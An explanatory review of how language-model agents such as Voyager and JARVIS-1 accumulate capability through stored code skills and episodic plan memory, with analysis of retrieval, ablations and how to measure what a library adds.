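# Code skill libraries and episodic memory as accumulated capability in language-model agents

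## What do these agents accumulate when the model itself does not change?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts, sees the result and acts again, for example to browse the web, repair software or play video games. Since 2023, researchers have given some agents a store outside the model, where the agent saves working programs or records of past attempts and looks them up in later tasks. The store grows while the model does not change, so these agents can improve without further training. People can also read and count the store's contents, which they cannot easily do with abilities inside a model.

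These stores are relevant to an older claim in AI safety theory, that an agent with almost any goal has reason to improve its own reasoning, knowledge and skill. Comparing that claim with real agents requires being precise about what they accumulate, because a larger store does not necessarily make an agent more capable.

### The loop and the context window

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which developers adjust during training and normally leave unchanged afterwards. Given some text, the model produces more text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The scaffold, the fixed program around the model, turns that text into action. It supplies the prompt, passes the model's commands to a browser or a game, feeds the results back, and holds the rules for what to save. *Toward Efficient Agents*, a survey by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026),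 describes each turn of this loop as memory, planning, tool use and observation. Its formal definition of an agent includes a memory state and a rule for updating it from the current memory and any new information. This rule can update the memory without changing the model's weights.

Everything that influences an agent's next action must be in either the model's weights or its context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. The context has a maximum size, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists as one million tokens for that model, released in September 2026. That is about 2,500 pages, based on the estimate in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* that 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages. An agent on a long job can still fill it, because the output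 of each step becomes part of the input to the next.

An agent loses its context when a session ends. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and approaches the hundred-and-first as if it were new. If the model's weights are fixed, the scaffold has to store information outside the model and bring it back later. Kang (2026), in *Memory-Skill Isomorphism*, points out that stored knowledge cannot change an action unless it re-enters the context. The scaffold can include a short list of notes in every prompt, but loading a larger store in full would overwhelm the context window, which is the reason Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation gives for keeping notes outside it. Most stores therefore need retrieval, a step that selects a few entries for the current task and adds them to the context.

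### The life of one entry

Much of the early evidence comes from Minecraft, a video game in which the player digs up a landscape made of blocks and combines the materials into tools and other objects. The game sets no final goal, but players need simpler tools to get the materials for better ones. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and only a pickaxe of iron or better can mine diamond. Researchers therefore measure an agent's progress by how far it gets through the sequence of wood, stone, iron and diamond tools.

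Suppose an agent's task is to make a stone shovel. The model writes a short program, the scaffold runs it, and the game returns an error message that two sticks are missing. The model revises the program, and the second version works. Before saving it, most systems apply an admission rule, a condition that an entry must meet to be stored. In *Voyager*, an early Minecraft agent (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a second instance of the model judges from the state of the game whether the task is complete. *Selm* (2026) describes a stricter version, which first tests candidate skills on held-out tasks and later retires those that prove to be of little use.

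In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) calls the line between candidates and admitted entries the most important boundary in the process. Agents can generate plausible skills very easily, but a library only improves if something filters them. The filter can establish that the shovel program worked, and perhaps that it works on similar tasks, but not that anyone will want another shovel. As Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) puts it, an agent that is to learn from experience has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

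The scaffold now stores the program together with a description, say "craft a stone shovel from cobblestone and sticks", and an embedding of that description. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. Real embeddings are hundreds or thousands of numbers long, but two are enough to show the principle. Let the shovel program have the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and let a stored program for fighting zombies have (0.8, −0.6). A new task arrives, "make a stone pickaxe", with the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

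cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. All three lists have length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the similarity equals the numerator. This gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 for the pickaxe task and the shovel program, and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for the pickaxe task and the zombie program.

A retrieval rule then turns similarities into a choice. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, write theirs as

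Q(x) = TopK({s in A : cos(e_x, e_s) ≥ τ}, K)

where e_x is the embedding of the task, e_s that of a skill, and A the set of active skills for that type of task. In words: take the skills whose similarity reaches the threshold τ, and keep the best K of them. They set τ to 0.45 and K to 3. (They also train their model as they go, so its weights do change, but the retrieval step would work in the same way with a frozen one.) Under this rule the shovel program goes in front of the model and the zombie program stays in the store. The model may call the shovel program, borrow a few lines from it or ignore it. If it does make use of the program, that counts as reuse, because the task is a different one from the task that produced the entry.

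A stored entry whose description resembles the task may not be useful, and retrieval can miss the right entry even when it is in the store. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, reports on an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected six entries before seeing each task. The selection included the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle recurred and its rule was available.

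### Programs, lessons and records

The agent could store three kinds of entry from the shovel episode. One is the program, a code skill. Another is a written lesson, such as "make at least two sticks before starting on a stone tool". The third is an episodic record of the agent's situation (in a forest with three logs), its plan, its one failure for lack of sticks, and its eventual success. JARVIS-1, another Minecraft agent from 2023, stores past plans in this third form.

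A program is the easiest of the three to check because one can run it. Li notes that a lesson can be tested only indirectly, through success on later tasks that draw on it. Episodic records differ from both in content, which Jiang and colleagues describe as the difference between how to act and what happened. Kang adds that records and procedures should be updated differently. The agent should append new records without changing old ones, to preserve the past as it was, but it should rewrite a procedure to reflect the best current method and then check it again. The distinction is not sharp, though. Kang's own system keeps remembered lessons and procedures in the same file format, and a model that follows an old plan step by step is using a record as a procedure.

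The word "skill" covers all this and more. Li finds six senses of it in the literature:

- executable programs;
- natural-language lessons;
- packages that bundle instructions with optional code, usually around a file named SKILL.md;
- trained adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights;
- memory traces;
- bare labels for what an agent is supposed to be able to do.

Li treats the first four as skills proper and the last two as borderline. Adapters don't apply when the model's weights stay fixed. That leaves stored, reusable procedures, usually programs or written instructions, that the agent can call or read in later tasks. A skill library is a collection of these procedures with a way to find them. The same Python function is an ordinary tool if a developer supplies it ready-made, but a skill in Li's sense if the agent proposed it, got it past a check and may revise it later.

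### Items, entries and capability

Three quantities are easy to confuse, especially in Minecraft: the items the agent holds in the game world, such as planks or iron bars; the entries in its store; and its capability, meaning how often it succeeds at tasks. An agent that digs stone all day gains items but may add no entries to its store. For one of their tests, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory and put it in a new world, but let it keep its library.

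The number of files an agent saves also looks like a poor measure of its ability. Lorica describes an experiment in which an older model saved 413 files of notes, while a newer one made far more progress with only 10. Because the models differ, we cannot tell from this comparison whether the extra files did any harm.

A better measure is the expected success of the whole arrangement over a stated set of tasks:

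C(M, L) = E[success on task t given M and L]

Here M is the model in its scaffold, L is the library including its retrieval rule, and t is a task drawn from the set. The average is over tasks and repeated attempts, because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate skills, uses the same approach, averaging a configuration's expected outcome on each task over the task population. The contribution of the whole library is C(M, L) − C(M, ∅), where ∅ is an empty store. To measure this in practice, Lorica recommends comparing the agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks.

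C is meaningful only for a specified set of tasks and a specified budget. The tasks matter because a library of Minecraft programs presumably won't help an agent fill in tax returns. The budget matters because a library changes both what the agent knows and, as Zhang stresses, how much computation it uses. C also counts only successes, so it can miss gains in efficiency. *SkillTester* (2026), a benchmark for skills, gives credit when the agent succeeds with and without a skill but uses fewer resources with it. If the number of steps is capped, some of these gains will appear in C as extra successes, but without a cap C won't reflect them.

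### The marginal value of an entry

The marginal value of an entry e is the change in capability when it is taken out and everything else stays put:

v(e) = C(M, L) − C(M, L without e)

This has little to do with counting. In an invented set of 100 Minecraft tasks, 80 are simple jobs, such as making planks, at which the model alone succeeds 90% of the time. The other 20 require smelting iron, at which it succeeds 10% of the time.

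| Contents of the store | Success on 80 simple tasks | Success on 20 iron tasks | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 10% | 0.74 |
| 100 programs for simple jobs | 90% | 10% | 0.74 |
| 1 reliable smelting program | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| 2 copies of the smelting program | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

The hundred programs all work, and the agent may well use them constantly, but their total contribution is zero because they do only what the model could already do. The single smelting program contributes 0.16.

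In the last row, the store holds two copies, so removing either one changes nothing and each has a marginal value of zero, but removing both lowers performance by 0.16. If the smelting program instead works only by calling a second program that builds the furnace, removing either program drops success on the iron tasks back to 10%, so each has a marginal value of 0.16, and so does the pair. More generally, Zhang states that the effects of individual skills do not add up to the effect of a library. Anyone pruning a store therefore has to delete one entry at a time and measure again after each deletion, as Shen and colleagues do when they retire skills.

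Their measure is the same subtraction, restricted to tasks whose runs load the skill. The results are comparable with v(e) only after adjusting for how common those tasks are. For example, a skill that adds 40 percentage points on 5% of tasks adds 2 points overall, assuming that removing it does not affect results on the other 95%.

Counting uses would be much less work than removing entries, but Li warns that frequent use need not mean usefulness. Zhang gives an example. Suppose every run succeeds with probability one half, with or without the library, and the agent happens to retrieve a skill in exactly the runs that will succeed. Every run with a skill succeeds and every run without one fails, even though the library has contributed nothing. Counting uses can also miss a skill's real effects. *SkillTester* gives a skill no credit on a task unless the agent invokes it, but Zhang points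 out that having skill names and descriptions in the prompt can alter behaviour, for better or worse, even if the agent never opens the skill. Removing the entry captures that effect.

A marginal value of zero also doesn't show whether the entry is unhelpful or the agent just never found it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) separates these cases by running each task with no skill, with the relevant skills chosen by a person, and with a full library from which the agent has to choose for itself. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) does something similar for one skill at a time, measuring its benefit first when it is the only skill in the workspace and then among others that could distract the agent from it.

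Measuring an entry's value takes many runs. Zhang calculates that if an agent succeeds half the time both with and without a skill, and gets three tries at each task under each condition, the version with the skill will look worse on about 34% of tasks by chance alone. Valuing every entry in a library of 100 would mean repeating the whole test set several times for each of 101 stores. Shen and colleagues limit the number of runs by auditing at most four skills per round, chosen from those retrieved most often, so an entry that the agent never retrieves never gets a measured value.

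## How does Voyager build its skill library, and how much does the library add?

Most accounts of skill libraries start with Voyager, the Minecraft agent that Wang and colleagues built in 2023. Voyager fully automated the building of its skill library. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 chose the tasks, wrote the programs and judged whether they had worked, and the scaffold stored the programs that passed.

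Voyager far outperformed the other agents of its time, but it differed from them in several ways, so most of its headline results are weak evidence of how much the library contributed. The more useful experiments compare Voyager with a version that lacks only the library.

### Choosing the next task

An automatic curriculum proposes an agent's next task based on its current state and record. Voyager uses a GPT-4 prompt for this. The prompt, written in the player's voice, gives the ultimate goal as discovering "as many diverse things as possible" and becoming the world's best Minecraft player. It also describes the player's inventory, equipment, surroundings and position, and lists the tasks completed and failed so far. The scaffold adds nearby creatures to the prompt after five completed tasks, and health, hunger and time of day after fifteen. From the fifteenth task on, GPT-3.5, a cheaper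 model, also generates a few questions and answers about the game to give GPT-4 more context.

Under the prompt's other rules, the next task should be novel and interesting, but not too hard given the player's resources and skills. The player should repeat a task only to get materials for something harder. Building a shelter is not allowed, even at night, because the player is supposed to be exploring. Building and planting in general are also not allowed, because GPT-4 accepted only text at the time and the agent could not check what a structure looked like.

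Wang and colleagues describe the result as a form of novelty search inside the model's context. Novelty search is an older family of algorithms that reward behaviour for differing from earlier behaviour rather than for approaching a fixed objective. These algorithms usually calculate how different a behaviour is, but Voyager does not. Instead, GPT-4 reads the list of completed tasks and the instruction to find something new, and uses what it learnt about Minecraft in training to pick a feasible task. In a desert, for example, it might propose collecting sand and cactus before looking for iron.

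### From a task to a stored program

GPT-3.5 first writes general advice on how to do the task. The scaffold combines this advice with the latest feedback from the game and uses the result to retrieve five skills from the library. In a test on 309 samples, the right skill ranked first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they decided which skill was right.

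GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. Its prompt contains the five skills and a set of functions that the researchers wrote, which mine a block, craft or smelt an item, kill a creature, or explore until some condition holds. These functions are available whatever the library contains. In the prompt, the researchers also tell GPT-4 that other functions will build on the new one, so the new function should be generic and not assume that the player already has any particular item.

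The scaffold runs the function in the game and collects messages and errors. A second instance of GPT-4, acting as a critic, reads the player's state and judges whether the task is done. For a task to kill a zombie, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof. If the critic judges the task incomplete, it suggests what to fix, and the first instance revises its code. After four failed rounds, the scaffold records the task as failed and requests a different one, though the curriculum can propose the old one again later. If the critic judges the task complete, the scaffold stores the program with a description written by GPT-3.5.

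Voyager therefore adds a skill to its library after a single run that the critic, itself a model, judges successful. The critic makes mistakes in both directions. Wang and colleagues mention that it sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence of a dead spider. Smyth and Suglia (2025) measured the opposite error in *VoyagerVision*, an extension that adds screenshots so that the agent can attempt building tasks. Across fifty attempts at five kinds of structure, the critic reported 20 successes, of which a manual check confirmed 18. Both errors were among the four pyramids it passed. Checking an inventory is easier than checking a pyramid, so the original Voyager probably admitted fewer failures, but nobody seems to have measured this.

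### One skill that calls another

Wang and colleagues print five of Voyager's stored skills in their appendix. One of them, craftWoodenPlanks, does roughly the following:

```
log = a type of log in the inventory, or nothing
if log is nothing:
    run mineWoodLog
plank = the type of plank that matches log
craft plank
```

The function mineWoodLog must be an earlier skill, because the researchers did not supply it. Getting a log is the natural first task in Minecraft. Once the agent can do that, a program for making planks needs only one line to handle a lack of wood. Two of the other printed skills work the same way. A program for smelting iron calls craftFurnace, and one for catching fish calls craftFishingRod. Wang and colleagues say that building skills from other skills in this way makes the agent's abilities compound.

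The plank program also has a bug that appears only when it calls the older skill. It checks for a log at the start and runs mineWoodLog if it finds none, but it doesn't check again afterwards. It therefore still has no log type, can't find a matching plank, and fails at the crafting step. A second call would work, because the inventory would then contain a log. My best guess is that the critic missed the bug because the player was already carrying a log when the program first ran, so it skipped the faulty branch.

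Three of the five printed skills also have a fixed quantity in their code. One smelts five pieces of iron, one mines ten blocks of deepslate and one catches five fish. GPT-4 had instructions to write generic code, but the curriculum's tasks take the form "Smelt [quantity] [item]", and the programs tend to use the quantity in the task. An agent that later needs eight pieces of iron has to adapt the old program or write another one.

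### Exploration and ablations

In three runs, Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 distinct items within 160 prompting iterations, each of which is one round of asking GPT-4 for code. Wang and colleagues adapted existing agents to Minecraft and told them to get as many items as possible. AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into subgoals, collected 11, 22 and 25. ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, and Reflexion, which adds written self-criticism, never collected more than five.

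Three runs are enough to establish a gap of that size, but the library alone can't explain it, because AutoGPT also lacks Voyager's curriculum and critic.

Ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, help to separate the effects of Voyager's components. When Wang and colleagues replaced the curriculum with a random choice among 101 items that Voyager had previously obtained, the agent found 93% fewer items, since many tasks are impossible in the wrong order. Removing the critic reduced the number by 73%. With GPT-4 writing the code, the agent found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5.

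The Voyager paper gives no percentage in its text for the library's contribution, but it reports that the agent's progress tended to level off in the later stages without the library. That makes sense if late items depend on long chains of earlier steps, which an agent without a library has to program afresh each time. The comparison is close to a matched control because the agent without the library still had its curriculum, critic, inventory and the researchers' own functions.

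### Progress through the tools

Voyager reached wooden tools almost as quickly without the skill library as with it (7 iterations against 6), and it was slightly slower to reach stone tools with the library (11 against 9). It reached iron tools in 21 iterations with the library and 29 without. One of the three runs with the library reached a diamond tool, at iteration 102, and none of the runs without it did.

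These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The iron figures are 21 ± 7 and 29 ± 11 iterations. If the ± values are standard deviations, the difference of 8 iterations has a standard error of about 7.5, so it could easily be due to chance. The diamond result is even weaker evidence, because only one of the six runs found a diamond. If the library had no effect, there would still be a 50% chance that this run was one of the three with a library.

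Later re-runs of Voyager show roughly how much its results vary for reasons other than the skill library. Smyth and Suglia ran it with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, and stopped after 30 iterations. In *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) ran it six times on each of two models as a baseline for their own system.

| Version | Model | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
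|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with library | GPT-4 | 6 (3/3) | 11 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |
| Original, without library | GPT-4 | 7 (3/3) | 9 (3/3) | 29 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Smyth and Suglia | GPT-4o | 11 (3/3) | 19 (3/3) | 25 (2/3) | not attempted |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 6 (6/6) | 13 (6/6) | 34 (6/6) | 99 (2/6) |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 9 (6/6) | 24 (6/6) | 60 (4/6) | 94 (1/6) |

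The entries are average iterations, with the share of runs that succeeded in brackets. Voyager with GPT-5-mini and a library took longer to reach iron than the original did without a library, so changing the model matters at least as much as removing the library. Neither group re-ran the version without a library, so the original three runs are still the only evidence here on how much the library adds to tool progress.

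### The new-world test

Another problem with the exploration runs is that the player keeps everything it has collected, even if it dies and the scaffold revives it. An agent late in a run therefore has both a larger library and more iron, and either could explain its progress.

The new-world test separates the two, because the player keeps its library but starts with no items. Wang and colleagues set four tasks: make a diamond pickaxe, make a golden sword, make a compass, and fill a bucket with lava. None of these items appears in the lists of what Voyager collected during exploration. GPT-4 replaced the curriculum by splitting each task into subgoals. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 iterations.

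| Task | Voyager with library | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 ± 3 (3/3) | 36 (2/3) | 39 (1/3) | none (0/3) |
| Golden sword | 18 ± 7 (3/3) | 30 ± 9 (3/3) | 30 (1/3) | none (0/3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 ± 5 (3/3) | 27 ± 9 (3/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| Compass | 18 ± 2 (3/3) | 26 ± 3 (3/3) | 30 (2/3) | none (0/3) |

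Without its library, Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 trials. GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft, together with the researchers' functions and the critic, was enough for it to work out nearly everything from scratch. In terms of the measure C from the previous section, the library raised success from 0.92 to 1.00, a difference of one trial.

The gain in speed is much clearer. Averaged over the four tasks, the agent needed 19 iterations with the library and about 30 without it, a saving of 36%. The true saving is probably a bit larger, because the figure of 36 iterations for the diamond pickaxe seems to leave out the failed attempt. C would also have reflected this gain under a tighter limit. If Wang and colleagues had stopped every attempt after 25 iterations, most attempts with the library would probably have finished and most without it would not, which would have made the same library look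 essential.

The library very probably saved time, though the size of the saving is uncertain. Voyager did better with the library on all four tasks, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if the library made no difference. On the three tasks where both versions always succeeded, the library saved an average of 8.7 iterations, with a standard error of about 3, again treating the ± values as standard deviations and the trials as independent. The true saving could be anywhere from a couple of iterations to about fifteen. With only three trials per condition, it is hard to tell whether the library helped on individual tasks. For example, the lava bucket took 6 fewer iterations with the library, but the standard error was also about 6.

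The three attempts may not be fully independent. Wang and colleagues don't say whether each used a library from a separate exploration run or all used the same one. If there was only one library, repeating the attempts doesn't show whether another exploration run would produce one as good.

The tasks were also new in a fairly limited sense. All four require iron. The player needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamond, gold and the redstone in a compass, and needs iron to make a bucket. Voyager had made iron tools in all three of its exploration runs. The test shows that the library helps with new combinations of familiar steps in an unfamiliar place, but it doesn't measure whether the library helps with tasks that have little in common with the agent's earlier ones.

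Building the library also takes an exploration run of 160 iterations. The library then saves about 11 iterations per task, so it would take around 15 tasks like these to make up for that run, if the exploration had no other use.

AutoGPT succeeded in none of 12 trials without Voyager's skill library and in 4 of 12 with it. If the library had no effect and four of the 24 trials would have succeeded anyway, all four would be trials with the library about 5% of the time. This is decent evidence that the stored programs are useful outside the scaffold that produced them, at least to an agent running on the same model.

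But AutoGPT with the library succeeded in 4 of 12 trials, while Voyager without it succeeded in 11. The main remaining difference is Voyager's critic, which checks whether each subgoal was achieved. AutoGPT treats a subgoal as complete if its code runs without an error, even if the player gained nothing. On these tasks, proper checking therefore helped more than the library did.

### How large was the library, and why did it grow?

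Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many skills Voyager stored or how often it used each one. A run of 160 iterations can't produce more than 160 skills, because each skill takes at least one iteration. A Voyager library that Shi and colleagues tried to tidy up had 58. Without counts of use, we can't tell from the original results whether the time saved came from a handful of programs or from most of the library. Other researchers have since counted reuse in similar systems.

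Voyager's library would grow even if GPT-4 were indifferent to it, so its growth isn't evidence that the agent wants to become more capable. Wang and colleagues describe the agent's exploration as "driven by curiosity", but this curiosity consists of a prompt that asks for novel and interesting tasks. The scaffold adds each program to the library once the critic approves it, and never prompts GPT-4 to decide whether the program is worth keeping.

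Skills can accumulate because of the prompt, the scaffold or the model. In Voyager, the prompt and scaffold are enough to explain the accumulation, and the size of the library is not a good indicator of the model's contribution. In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted Voyager to Crafter, a simpler survival game inspired by Minecraft. Three runs with the same model and rules ended with 615, 909 and 1,707 skills. The average library had 1,368 skills in a version of the game with no zombies and 590 in one with twice the usual number. Because runs with the same setup differed so much, this gap may be partly chance, but an agent that dies sooner would plausibly finish fewer tasks and so store fewer programs.

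GPT-4 had some freedom in choosing tasks, and it might have favoured ones that would be useful later. Testing this would mean replacing the instruction to seek novelty with a different goal and seeing which tasks GPT-4 chose. None of Voyager's ablations do this. Even the random curriculum replaces GPT-4's choices, not its goal.

### How the design spread

Voyager is one of only two papers from 2023 that Li surveyed. The main group has none from 2024, 19 from 2025, and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Li searched for the word "skill", so some of that rise may reflect the word coming into fashion. Researchers applied the idea to web and software agents in 2025, and to desktop computers, phones and large public registries of skills in 2026.

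The most widely used descendant is Anthropic's Agent Skills format, which defines the SKILL.md packages mentioned earlier. *EvoSkill* (2026) traces the format back to Voyager and describes how it saves context space. The agent starts with only a short summary of each skill, opens the full instructions when it needs them, and can run a script without reading it. According to *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the format has become an open standard, so people can move skills between products.

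The practice of having agents write their own skills has spread less, and *EvoSkill* notes that people still write most skills by hand. One reason may be that model-written skills don't reliably help. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which such skills lowered the success rate by an average of 1.3 percentage points compared with no skills, and helped in only one of five configurations. They suggest that Voyager did better because it could run its programs in a game and verify the results. That is probably right, although GPT-4, rather than the game, made the final judgment.

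Hand-written libraries can work very well. Odyssey, another Minecraft agent, comes with 183 hand-written skills. When Shi and colleagues loaded these into their own framework, the agent succeeded on the first attempt in all 18 trials on the standard sequence of tools. Their own system, which learnt about 30 skills from scratch, succeeded on 67% of first attempts and needed up to three attempts to reach 100%. But with Odyssey, somebody has to write new skills for each new kind of task.

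Robotics researchers have also adopted self-written skill libraries. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, describe ASPIRE, a system that writes control programs for a robot, works out why they fail, and saves notes on the repairs for use in other tasks. On a set of simulated manipulation tasks, its skill library and its tools for inspecting and re-running programs together raised success from 14% to 62%, but that figure does not separate the library's contribution from that of the tools. Deciding which programs to admit is also harder than in Minecraft, where a line of text lists exactly what the player is holding. In one test of models that judge from images whether a robot has succeeded, the best of thirteen had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. With an admission rule like Voyager's, a judge of that quality would let many failed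 programs into the library.

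## How does JARVIS-1 use its memory of past plans, and what does the memory add?

Unlike Voyager, which stores programs, JARVIS-1 (released later in 2023 by a different team) stores records of past successes. Each record holds a Minecraft task, the situation the agent was in and a plan that worked. For a new task, the agent looks up similar tasks in similar situations and uses the old plans as examples.

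Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) tested JARVIS-1 on more than 200 tasks, and it outperformed four other language-model agents in all eleven task groups. It ran on ChatGPT and GPT-4, so its success rates are a poor guide to what agents can do today. Its design is still useful for studying episodic memory, but most of the paper's comparisons change other things as well as the memory.

### What the agent stores

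JARVIS-1's planner, a language model, breaks a task into short goals. For gathering materials, its controller, a separate model called STEVE-1, uses the screen image to turn each goal into mouse and keyboard actions. The game environment carries out crafting and smelting directly.

The planner works only with text, so a vision model compares the current view with about 1,000 sentences about Minecraft and passes the matching ones to the planner, such as a sentence about sheep on a plain. Before the agent acts, the planner predicts the inventory after each step of its plan, which can reveal a missing tool. If a step still fails in the game, the planner explains the failure and writes a new plan.

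The planner's prompt includes this example of a plan for a wooden axe:

1. Mine 3 logs.
2. Craft 12 planks from the logs.
3. Craft 4 sticks from 2 planks.
4. Craft a crafting table from 4 planks.
5. Craft the axe from 3 planks and 2 sticks.

When a plan succeeds, the scaffold stores it with the task, an image of the agent's view, and facts such as the agent's inventory and location. A plan succeeds if the agent gets the target item, which the scaffold can check in the inventory without relying on a language model's judgment. The memory can hold several plans for the same task because the best plan depends on the surroundings. To make a bed, for example, the agent might get wool from sheep in one place and string from spiders in another.

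According to the paper's main text, the scaffold records the situation at the time of planning, but an appendix has it doing so on completion. Recording at planning time makes more sense, because retrieval compares the stored view with what the agent sees before it starts.

### Retrieving plans for an enchanting table

Suppose the task is to craft an enchanting table, starting with an empty inventory. This takes more than 20 sub-goals, and the agent may never have done it before, so searching its memory for "enchanting table" could find nothing. The planner therefore reasons backward to the book, diamonds and obsidian that the table requires. It could go further, since mining obsidian takes a diamond pickaxe, but the scaffold limits how far back it can reason.

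The scaffold turns each sub-goal into a text query and uses CLIP, which embeds both text and images, to compare the query with the task in each stored entry. It keeps the entries above a similarity threshold, ranks them by how closely their stored view matches the current one, and takes the best for each sub-goal. If one plan for getting a book comes from a grassy plain and another from a cave, an agent on a plain will get the first.

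Wang, Cai and colleagues write the visual ranking as

p_η(z | x) ∝ CLIP_v(s_z)ᵀ CLIP_v(s_x)

where x is the current task, z a stored entry, s_z the view stored with that entry, s_x the current view, and CLIP_v the function that turns an image into an embedding. The weight of an entry is proportional to the dot product of the two embeddings, so entries with similar views get more weight. The formula for planning as a whole is

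p(y | x) ≈ Σ p_η(z | x) p_θ(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the k best entries and p_θ(y | x, z) is the probability that the planner writes plan y when it has entry z in its prompt. In words, the probability of a plan is an average over the retrieved entries, weighted by how well each one fits. This is an idealisation, because the planner doesn't write a separate plan for each entry. The scaffold puts the selected plans in the prompt as references, and the planner writes one new plan.

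### Practice with a shared memory

JARVIS-1 fills its memory by practising before the evaluation. In each round, the model is prompted to assess the agent's current abilities and choose tasks from a fixed pool. Voyager's curriculum can propose any task within its prompt's rules, but the tasks JARVIS-1 chose followed a similar path, roughly from wood to stone to metal.

The scaffold gives a batch of tasks to several copies of the agent, each in its own game world. The copies share one memory, so a plan that works for one is available to the others. A new round starts when they finish the batch, and practice ends when the memory reaches a set capacity.

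Wang, Cai and colleagues don't state that capacity or give a reason for it, and they suggest that the agent could keep collecting plans throughout its play. In any case, the limit is part of the scaffold and not a decision by the model, so the fact that JARVIS-1 stops collecting is no more evidence of the model's preferences than the growth of Voyager's library is.

### The comparison with DEPS

The strongest competitor in the paper was DEPS, an earlier agent that also revises its plans after failures but has no memory of past tasks. JARVIS-1's advantage grew with the difficulty of the tasks:

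| Task group | DEPS | JARVIS-1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 80.2% | 88.8% | 1.1 |
| Stone | 69.3% | 88.7% | 1.3 |
| Iron | 16.9% | 34.6% | 2.0 |
| Gold | 2.20% | 6.85% | 3.1 |
| Diamond | 2.42% | 8.99% | 3.7 |

JARVIS-1 also needed only two or three rounds of replanning to reach a workable plan, while DEPS needed more than six. Wang, Cai and colleagues attribute the advantage to experience, but JARVIS-1 differs from DEPS in other ways, such as checking its plans before acting on them, which would also reduce replanning.

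Any change that makes individual steps more reliable would produce a growing ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't show that memory is responsible, even though long tasks offer more opportunities to use old plans. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a 5-step task succeeds 59% of the time and a 20-step task 12%. Raising the rate per step to 95% increases these to 77% and 36%, an improvement by a factor of 1.3 for the short task and 3 for the long one.

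The main obstacle in the diamond tasks was often the controller, STEVE-1. Memory also can't do much about this, because even a perfect plan doesn't help if STEVE-1 fails to carry out its steps.

### Does a longer game show learning?

JARVIS-1 obtained a diamond pickaxe in 6.2% of games within 20 minutes and in 12.5% within 60. Wang, Cai and colleagues treat this increase, and the rising success rates for the items needed along the way, as evidence that the agent keeps improving as it plays. However, the share of games in which an agent has obtained an item can only rise or stay level over time, so these rates would rise even if the agent learnt nothing.

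Extra time alone could explain the increase, without any learning. If every 20 minutes brought an independent 6.2% chance of success, 17.5% of games would succeed within an hour. However, the paper's detailed results list a limit of 36,000 steps for the 6.2% figure, which is 30 minutes at the game's normal speed, and a starting inventory that includes an iron axe. With a 6.2% chance every 30 minutes, about 12% of games would succeed within an hour, almost exactly the observed rate. These estimates are rough because the chance of success isn't constant in real games, where the agent needs time to get down to the diamonds and its tools wear out.

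Extra time barely helped VPT, a model that learnt from videos of people playing and then practised this particular task. Its success rate rose from 2.5% to 3%. Wang, Cai and colleagues explain that pickaxes tend to break during long periods underground. JARVIS-1 then plans and makes a new one, whereas VPT often carries on with the wrong tool. This advantage comes from replanning, so JARVIS-1 might have had it even with an empty memory. JARVIS-1 had also completed four rounds of practice before these games began.

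### Success by memory size

The experiment closest to a matched control varies the number of stored successes. Wang, Cai and colleagues started with a version of JARVIS-1 without the memory and tested the agent at several stages of practice. By the end of the fourth round, the memory held 425 successful records. Success rates for all the key items, from early tools to diamond, rose as the memory grew. The model's weights, the planning method and the controller stayed the same, so this experiment is much better evidence of accumulated capability than the comparison with DEPS or the longer games.

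Two other results suggest that the content of the retrieved plans matters, beyond any benefit from simply having more text in the prompt, such as showing the planner the right format. The first comes from a comparison of three ways of retrieving plans, with the rest of the agent kept the same. Searching by the text of the task alone worked worst, reasoning backward to sub-goals first worked better, and adding the agent's current situation worked best. If any plan would do as an example, retrieving more suitable ones shouldn't help. The second result is that an agent that practised on tasks chosen by GPT did better at obtaining the diamond pickaxe than agents that practised for the same number of rounds on tasks in a human-written or random order.

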